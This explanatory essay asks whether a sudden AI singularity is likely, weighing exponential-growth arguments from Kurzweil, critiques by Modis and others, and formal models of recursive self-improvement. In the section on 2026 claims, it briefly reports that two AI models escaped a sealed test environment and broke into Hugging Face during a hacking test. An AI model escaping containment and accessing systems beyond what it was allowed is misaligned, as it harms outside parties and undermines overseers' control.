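# Is a sudden AI singularity likely? Exponential-growth arguments and the observed limits of current AI systems

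## What do people mean by a sudden singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological progress so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a place where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, which lies behind an event horizon, a boundary past which no outside observer can see. Writers on technology have borrowed from both fields, so one may mean growth that heads for infinity and another a future that nobody can predict.

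The use of "singularity" to describe technical change goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. Von Neumann thought that ever faster technical change was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He seems to have had ordinary human progress in mind. Later writers connected the idea to machines more intelligent than people, in different ways.

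### Three ideas under one name

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could put it to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which gives the better-known version of the argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

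Writers now use "intelligence explosion" for any dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, is called recursive self-improvement, though authors differ on whether the term still applies when humans take part. Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It implies a succession of better machines but doesn't establish how quickly they would arrive. Each step might take a day or a decade, and the gains might shrink from one step to the next.

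Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, focused more on what people can know in advance. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the name Singularity to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations far faster still would be about as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. AI was one of four routes he described to this point, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would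 be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the word for the pace of technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extrapolated long exponential trends in computing and other technologies to forecast change so fast and deep that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". But he held that growth rates would stay finite and that the curve would look vertical only to people with today's brains. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, calls the singularity "a future period" rather than an instant. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil thinks we can already make meaningful statements about life afterwards, and he expects people to merge with their machines and grow smarter along with them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*,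 reports that Kurzweil expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045. Vinge imagined a much faster change, and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event.

### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had begun or was close. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the end of the keynote at Google's developer conference in May that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on July 25: "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models, during an internal test of their hacking skills, had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI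 models.

Journalists had to work out for themselves what Altman meant, and they disagreed. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which the technology improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. An AI system could surpass humans without meeting either of the other two descriptions.

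In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions and found that none has been met. People can still switch the systems off, nobody has merged with a computer, and current AI falls far short of Good's machine, which would outdo every expert at everything. Marcus doubts that any single moment will deserve the name, and if one does, he does not expect it this decade.

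His complaint is mostly fair. Hassabis did offer an interpretation, but it rules out very little. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he interprets the word as one that "means the era that we're in". By contrast, the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) answers Altman by saying that the term "has a precise meaning", namely Vinge's. But Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, means something else by it.

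Altman and Hassabis also have a gradual process in mind. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman sees AI advancing along an exponential curve with no single defining moment. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that he expected the transformation to feel routine. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis expects very fast incremental improvement, with no particular day when superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) arrives.

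The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, thinks it may be impossible to know when we cross into a singularity. He points out that to someone falling into a black hole, everything still seems the same after they cross the event horizon. He may be right, but a singularity that no one notices would be hard to confirm or refute. The break-in at Hugging Face does little to settle whether one has begun, because it is evidence of how well companies control their AI systems, not of how fast those systems improve. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task that humans had assigned, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

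### A definition in three parts

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a statement definite enough to test. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the hypothesis, but he builds it from the writings of people who defend it, including Good, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers. It makes three claims:

1. AI systems will raise their own general intelligence through recursive self-improvement.
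2. Their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and will keep doing so for a sustained period.
3. The growth will go on until it produces a fundamental break in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of machines far more intelligent than people.

The third claim requires a great deal of growth. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers whom Thorstad cites, set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. As for "sudden", Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. He thinks one or the other is highly likely.

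Intelligence has no agreed unit. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but he doubts that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three million times in fifty years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make that true. Anyone testing the second claim has to choose a proxy for intelligence, and the choice affects the answer.

Any of the three claims can hold without the others. AI could help to design its successors while each improvement takes more effort than the last, so that progress stays steady. Progress could accelerate without a loop because companies hire more researchers and buy more computers. A break in history doesn't need an explosion either. The economics blog Noahpinion argued in 2026 that AI will become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years if progress continues at its current steady rate. Showing that AI now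 helps with AI research therefore establishes only part of the first claim and neither of the other two.

### How current systems learn

Today's best-known AI systems are large language models. These are neural networks, in effect very long formulas with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to improve the next ones. Predicting all kinds of text well requires grammar, many facts and some of the patterns of human reasoning, and the model learns these along the way.

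The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks repeatedly, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, says that in every field where people can check answers and give AI systems "thousands of rounds of practice", it has taken the systems only a few years to overtake first most people and then the top experts. He thinks AI research is one of these fields.

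When people speak of current systems improving themselves, they usually mean AI systems taking over the work of building the next model: devising training methods, writing the code, preparing practice tasks and running experiments. They seldom mean a model that rewrites its own numbers while in use. The work of building a model depends on compute, the computing power developers use to train and run models and carry out experiments. Developers track results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Many developers aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be well beyond AGI.

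### Four shapes of growth

The shape of the growth in Thorstad's second claim determines how sudden a singularity would be. Suppose some measure of ability is 1 today and will be 2 in five years. Four familiar curves pass through both points.

| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 every five years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
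| Exponential | doubles every five years | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 ÷ (10 − years elapsed) | 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite | – | – |
| Logistic | S-shaped, with a ceiling of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 7.4 | just under 10 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time never changes. A quantity that takes five years to double at the start still takes five years when it is a billion times larger. It becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Exponential growth also has no special moment of takeoff. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" where an exponential trend turns explosive, but where the knee appears on a graph depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

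In a hyperbola, by contrast, the percentage growth rate rises with the level. In the table, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. In symbols, an exponential obeys dx/dt = kx and this hyperbola obeys dx/dt = kx². The extra power of x makes the hyperbola reach infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before that date, and the important question is how far the growth has gone by then. Kurzweil claims something in between, a "double" exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time shrinks, but like an ordinary exponential, the curve stays finite at every date.

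Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. The second rate is fast by any historical standard but hardly an explosion, so most authors who model an intelligence explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth, usually hyperbolic. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

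A logistic curve looks much like an exponential early on, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Benchmark scores must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps improving, because no system can score above 100 percent. Other quantities flatten because they run into real limits. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model of the world's accelerating population growth that gave an infinite population by 2026. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, as Thorstad recounts, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Vinge allowed that computing might level off too. He wrote that if engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, its performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway.

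## Does a long exponential trend point to a singularity?

Vinge thought there would be no runaway if computer hardware performance levelled off. Kurzweil expects it not to level off this century, and much of his case for a singularity depends on that claim. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He applies the law to DNA sequencing, communications, miniaturisation and much else, but his best evidence comes from computing.

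### A century of cheaper computing

Moore's law is the best-known trend in computing. In the 1970s Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil considers this too narrow because it covers only one technology. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The formula he fitted to the data gives roughly one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion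 a second in 2000.

Kurzweil concedes that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology nears its limits, researchers put more effort into the next, and a new S-curve starts where the old one flattens. He counts at least four such transitions since 1890 and expected three-dimensional chips to bring another. So showing that today's chips are close to a physical limit doesn't refute his argument.

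He also offers a cause for the acceleration. Suppose that computing per dollar is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and that people add to this knowledge in proportion to the computing they have. Then dW/dt = kW, an ordinary exponential. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (Kurzweil's own algebra ends in a slower curve, but his equations do yield the "double" exponential he wants.)

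He extended the curve to forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049. He says that an error of several powers of ten in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move these dates by only a few years. His two most famous dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger with machines, concern what machines will do with this computing power. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects the merger to multiply people's intelligence a billionfold.

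### A smooth curve has no sudden part

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The amounts stay manageable for the first half of the board and then get out of hand. But every square, early or late, holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, so an observer at any point could say that the latest step outweighs all of history so far.

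An exponential curve also has no real "knee". Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who is one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics, shows this with a logarithmic scale in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so an exponential becomes a straight line.

Kurzweil's curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale because its doubling time shrinks, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045, as implied by his formula. The curve is still smooth in 2045. Kurzweil chose that year because it marks a billionfold increase, a level of machine intelligence he considers transformative. A thousandfold or trillionfold threshold would have given a different year.

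A steady trend can still have sudden effects if it crosses a threshold. Kurzweil notes that the general public didn't notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s. A decade later, it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. An AI system that becomes just good enough to replace a human researcher might cross a similar threshold. The argument for suddenness would then depend on what happens at the threshold, and the trend would only help predict when AI reaches it.

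The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponentials in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his singularity metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity, so it does not require a break in the curve. But such a horizon moves with the observer. If people can foresee about ten doublings ahead, they can do so at every date, and the future does not become obscure in any particular year.

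### Exponential or logistic?

The trend may also stop. A logistic curve starts out as an exponential, and the gap between the two follows a simple rule. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the early growth rate, the logistic is

L(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

and the exponential that matches it in the distant past is

E(t) = M e^(a(t − t₀)).

Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives L/E = 1 − L/M. When the logistic has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. At 10 percent of its ceiling it is 10 percent below, and at 50 percent it is half the exponential. The table shows a quantity that at first doubles every year and has a ceiling of 100.

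| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 50 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 7 | 200 | 66.7 | 67% |
| 9 | 800 | 88.9 | 89% |

In year 3, a forecaster would have to measure the quantity to within about 10 percent to notice any difference. In year 9, the exponential forecast is nine times too high.

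The bend is harder to spot in real data because an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate can absorb the early part of the slowdown. Modis gives the example of cumulative oil production in the United States. For 92 years, from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted the data about as well as a logistic did, and the two separated only when production had reached about 20 percent of the logistic's ceiling.

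Departures from a trend are even harder to see on graphs that cover many powers of ten. Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century spans more than fourteen. On a 20-centimetre-tall chart of that range, a computer with half the predicted performance would sit about 4 millimetres below the line. The machines scatter more widely than that around any smooth curve, so a trend could be halfway to its ceiling and still look straight.

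Modis concludes that there are no lasting exponentials in nature, only S-curves. He may be right over a long enough period, but that doesn't help much unless we can tell where the curve will level off, and its early part contains very little information about that. His own work on world population shows the problem. A logistic curve fitted to the data from 1900 to 2009 flattened during this century at under 10 billion people, while one fitted to the data from the year 0 to 2000 gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion around the year 2700. The two ceilings differ by a factor of more than 100, though he stresses how uncertain the second one is.

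Modis proposes a rule of thumb to get around this problem. He argues that a growing thing has little effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. A trend that already has serious effects should therefore have at most about a fourteenfold increase left. Computing seems to be a counterexample. Transistor-based computers were already helping to launch spacecraft around 1960, and by Kurzweil's figures, performance per dollar rose more than 100,000-fold between 1966 and 2000.

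Kurzweil and Modis disagree mainly about the transitions between technologies. Kurzweil thinks new S-curves will keep replacing old ones until well after this century. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually adds up to a large S-curve, which has its own ceiling. Italy, for example, built its railways in three waves that together followed a logistic curve. In Modis's model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. The ever shorter intervals between new technologies, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration, could therefore mean that growth is nearing its ceiling.

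Five computing technologies are too few to decide between the two. There is also a selection effect, since people write books about computing because it kept improving. Modis notes that cars stopped getting much faster once buyers no longer wanted more speed. Four successful transitions from one computing technology to the next are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they can't show that it will arrive on time or that the series will continue until 2045.

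### More computing and more intelligence

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* observes that the singularity theory is fundamentally a claim about the growth of machine intelligence. Even if computing continues on Kurzweil's curve, calculations per dollar are only an input to that growth.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of performance. If computing power doubles every year for ten years, it grows by a factor of 1,024, but performance rises by just ten equal steps. An exponential trend in hardware would then produce steady rather than explosive progress.

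However, whether a gain is "linear" depends partly on the unit. Elo, the usual rating scale in chess and Go, is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each time. So these results show that ability doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as hardware, but they don't prove that machine intelligence grows slowly in every sense that matters. If the aim is a more accurate weather forecast, the extra computing still produces only a linear gain.

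Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves had raised a related objection in October 2011, in an article for *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". Allen wrote that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that none of this was likely by 2045. His main reason was what he called the "complexity brake": the further scientists get into a system as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows.

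In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. He also made more substantial arguments, which the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints alongside Allen's. He said Allen had confused a single technology with the overall trend. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until that stopped working, and then transistors took over. He also compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual inventions and technology as a whole.

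I find the analogy weaker than it looks.

A gas contains an enormous number of molecules that move almost independently, whereas the major inventions in computing are few and depend on one another. Even for a gas, the gas laws no longer hold once it is cold enough to condense.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen supposed. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome specifying it contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the brain must repeat a limited set of patterns many times. This shows that a small amount of information can produce a brain, but the result could still be hard for scientists to understand, since simple rules often have complicated consequences.

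Allen's premise that advanced software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition now looks weaker, because developers built today's language models without one. Kurzweil noted in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain works. But he too expected brain research to guide the way to human-level AI, and that research has contributed little to language models. The complexity brake may still slow other sciences, and perhaps AI research, but it did not stop AI at the point where Allen expected.

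### Counting milestones

Kurzweil applies his law to far more than computers. He argues that the major steps in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the first humans to the World Wide Web, have come closer and closer together. A central graph in his 2005 book plots data that Modis collected, and Modis has since become the main critic of how Kurzweil uses them.

The data consist of 302 milestones from fifteen timelines by different authors. Modis grouped them into 28 clusters, ranging from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He acknowledges weaknesses in the timelines. Only twelve were independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most covered only the period their author specialised in.

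To measure change, he defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 are about equally important. The change per milestone is then a constant divided by the gap between dates, so if the gaps shrink, change accelerates by definition. His argument therefore depends on whether the milestones really get closer together or only seem to.

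Historical milestones may only seem to crowd together near the present. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so a historian writing in 1500 might have listed milestones that clustered around 1500. Modis grants that this bias alone could explain the whole pattern. When someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

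Unlike the computing trend, this graph can produce a true mathematical singularity. When Modis fitted an exponential to the change per milestone, each gap between milestones was a bit less than half the one before. Infinitely many gaps that shrink like this add up to a finite time, as in the hyperbola described earlier. The fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year after that. A logistic-type curve fitted the same data slightly better and put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

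Modis's later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 has appeared, and takes this as confirmation that no singularity is coming. The infinite change due by 2023 did not arrive either, but his conclusion goes too far. He had warned that the date could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, and someone else might well count the rise of modern AI as a milestone of the 2010s. The test isn't very strict when the same person chooses the milestones and judges whether new ones have occurred. The data are too weak to support either Kurzweil's acceleration or Modis's slowdown.

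### Growth in jumps

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the history of world output as a series of periods, or growth modes, rather than one smooth curve. The economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate within each mode, and the rate jumps when a new way of living takes over. Hanson identifies three modes, hunting, farming and industry, and estimates that each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size might make the world economy double in days instead of years. Hanson thinks the pattern weakly suggests that this could happen within the next century.

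His account allows for quite sudden change without a knee, a hyperbola or a special date. It also reveals a weakness in trend extrapolation that affects sceptics' arguments as much as Kurzweil's. A statistician in 1700 with perfect records of the farming economy could have fitted an exponential very closely to many centuries of growth, but the curve would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

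But three modes contain only two transitions, which is too few to establish how often jumps occur or how large the next one will be. Estimates of output among hunters tens of thousands of years ago are also very rough, and the pattern doesn't identify what would cause another jump. Hanson's history is a good reason not to dismiss a sudden change as unprecedented, but it can't reliably predict one.

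### How far a trend can be trusted

Moore's law illustrates what extrapolation can do. In 1965 Moore put the doubling time at one year, and in 1975 he revised it to two. The difference hardly matters over two years, when the first rate predicts a fourfold increase and the second a twofold one, but over forty years the first predicts growth by a factor of a trillion and the second by a factor of a million. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for roughly four decades, so extending the revised trend a few years at a time gave good predictions.

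Such forecasts work while the causes of the trend persist. In computing, these include customers who want faster machines, companies that can afford ever larger investments, and engineers who still have ideas to try. Checking each of these causes gives better warning of a slowdown or a speed-up than the shape of the curve does. Extending a curve fitted to the past relies on the assumption that the same causes will keep working in the same way, so the curve alone can't reveal a break in the trend. The case for a sudden singularity needs a new cause, and the main candidate is AI that takes over the research behind the trend.

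## How could AI that improves AI make growth explode?

Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, but he did not say how much each new machine would improve on the last. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument with explicit premises. He argues that systems at least as intelligent as an average human (AI) will exist, that systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+) will follow soon after, and that AI+ will soon lead to superintelligence (AI++), unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents this.

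The step from AI to AI+ depends on how developers reach human level. If they copy a human brain in software, making the copy more accurate won't make it more intelligent. But if they use a learning algorithm, they can probably pass human level by improving it a little further. Chalmers thinks at least one method that can be extended this way is likely to work.

The explosion happens in the last step. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If it is also 10 percent better at designing intelligent machines, it can build a successor that exceeds it by another 10 percent, and so on. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings "proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". At 10 percent per generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in about 48 generations. But if the gain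 halves each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, all the generations together add only about 21 percent.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He responds by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small advantage in design ability, he says, let Turing design a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the early days of computing can't show that small gains in ability will keep producing large gains in results. But Chalmers's argument only requires this pattern to last for enough generations of AI to reach superintelligence.

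Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It needs only an ability, plausibly programming, that helps to produce systems with more of that same ability. Other abilities then explode only if they rise along with programming. Chalmers expects many to do so, but he says it is an open question how closely they are connected.

The proportionality thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Those 48 generations take 48 years at one a year, or four years at one a month. To get a sudden change, Chalmers adds a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on these computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as in the hyperbola described earlier, and infinitely many fit into four years.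 If each generation of machines is also 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within those four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks both could still go far beyond human levels in a relatively short time.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the formula:

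rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Growth can explode only if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level, meaning that AI would be easy to improve at that point. A new AI might quickly absorb a huge library, or its owners might move it to much more hardware. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* replied that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before reaching human level. Language models support this reply, since developers trained them with enormous amounts of text and hardware long before they could do research.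 The commenter concluded that the case for a fast takeoff has to depend on optimisation power, the effort put into improving the AI, which would surge once the AI does most of that work itself.

Such a surge doesn't guarantee an explosion. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially. It grows faster than that only if optimisation power rises more than proportionately or recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises, growth can slow even as the machines doing the work become more intelligent.

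### A growth equation

Economists model this contest between effort and difficulty with an equation from Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain why rich countries need more and more researchers to keep technology growing at a steady rate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces how recent authors have adapted it to AI.

They usually replace intelligence, which has no agreed unit, with software efficiency. Call it A. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. Call the research effort that goes into improving the software R. Then

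growth rate of A = R^a / A^b

where the units are chosen to make any constant equal to 1.

The exponent a describes how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate a fixed-size team can achieve.

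As long as people do the research, research effort R depends on how many researchers companies hire. To keep efficiency A growing at a constant rate, R^a has to rise as fast as A^b, so each doubling of R supports a/b doublings of A. The ratio a/b is the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Whenever A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

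growth rate of A = A^a / A^b = A^(a−b)

If a is larger than b, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, r is 1 and growth stays exponential. If a is smaller than b, r is below 1 and growth slows down. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which can then achieve r further doublings, so an explosion requires r to be above 1.

The table starts from A = 1 and an initial growth rate of 1 a year. If that rate stayed constant, A would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year.

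| Year | a − b = −0.2 (r below 1) | a − b = 0 (r = 1) | a − b = 0.2 (r above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The outer columns come from the same formula. If c stands for a − b, the solution is

A = (1 − ct)^(−1/c)

With c = 0.2, this becomes 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which is 1/0.2^5 = 3,125 at year 4. At year 5 the bracket is zero and the formula diverges. With c = −0.2, it becomes (1 + 0.2t)^5, which is 2^5 = 32 at year 5 and finite at every later date.

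Small differences in the exponents eventually have enormous effects, but after one year the slowest and fastest cases are only about 20 percent apart. In the fastest case, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and in the slowest, about 15 percent more. Telling the two apart early on would require quite precise measurements of an automated research programme's progress.

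Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the slow column, efficiency grows 32-fold in five years, although its growth rate has halved by then. If full automation greatly raised the starting growth rate, progress could be very fast for several years without any explosion.

How quickly an explosion would develop depends on the difference between a and b, so r alone doesn't determine that either. If a is 1.2 and b is 1, r is 1.2 and the formula diverges at year 5. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the difference is only 0.1 and the formula diverges at year 10.

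### Why the curve never reaches infinity

The fast column is hyperbolic, so it must stop holding before year 5, and Ord isn't sure anyone in the field disagrees. But even if growth stopped at year 4, software would be more than 3,000 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 55 times under exponential growth.

Explosive growth must stop partly because any given task needs a minimum amount of computation, however good the software, and because chips and energy are limited. As A nears such a limit, further improvements get harder to find and r falls below 1. The equation leaves this out because it keeps a and b the same at every level of A.

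The time that improvements take also limits growth. The equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but real improvements arrive in rounds, in which developers design a change, train or adjust a model, test it and then deploy it. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets this condition. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date, no matter how much each round adds.

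Suppose that in the fast case above, improvements take effect only once a year, when a new model replaces the old one. A is then 26 at year 4 instead of 3,125, and 76 at year 5 instead of infinite. It still grows quickly, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Part of the difference arises because annual compounding is slower than continuous compounding, as with bank interest.

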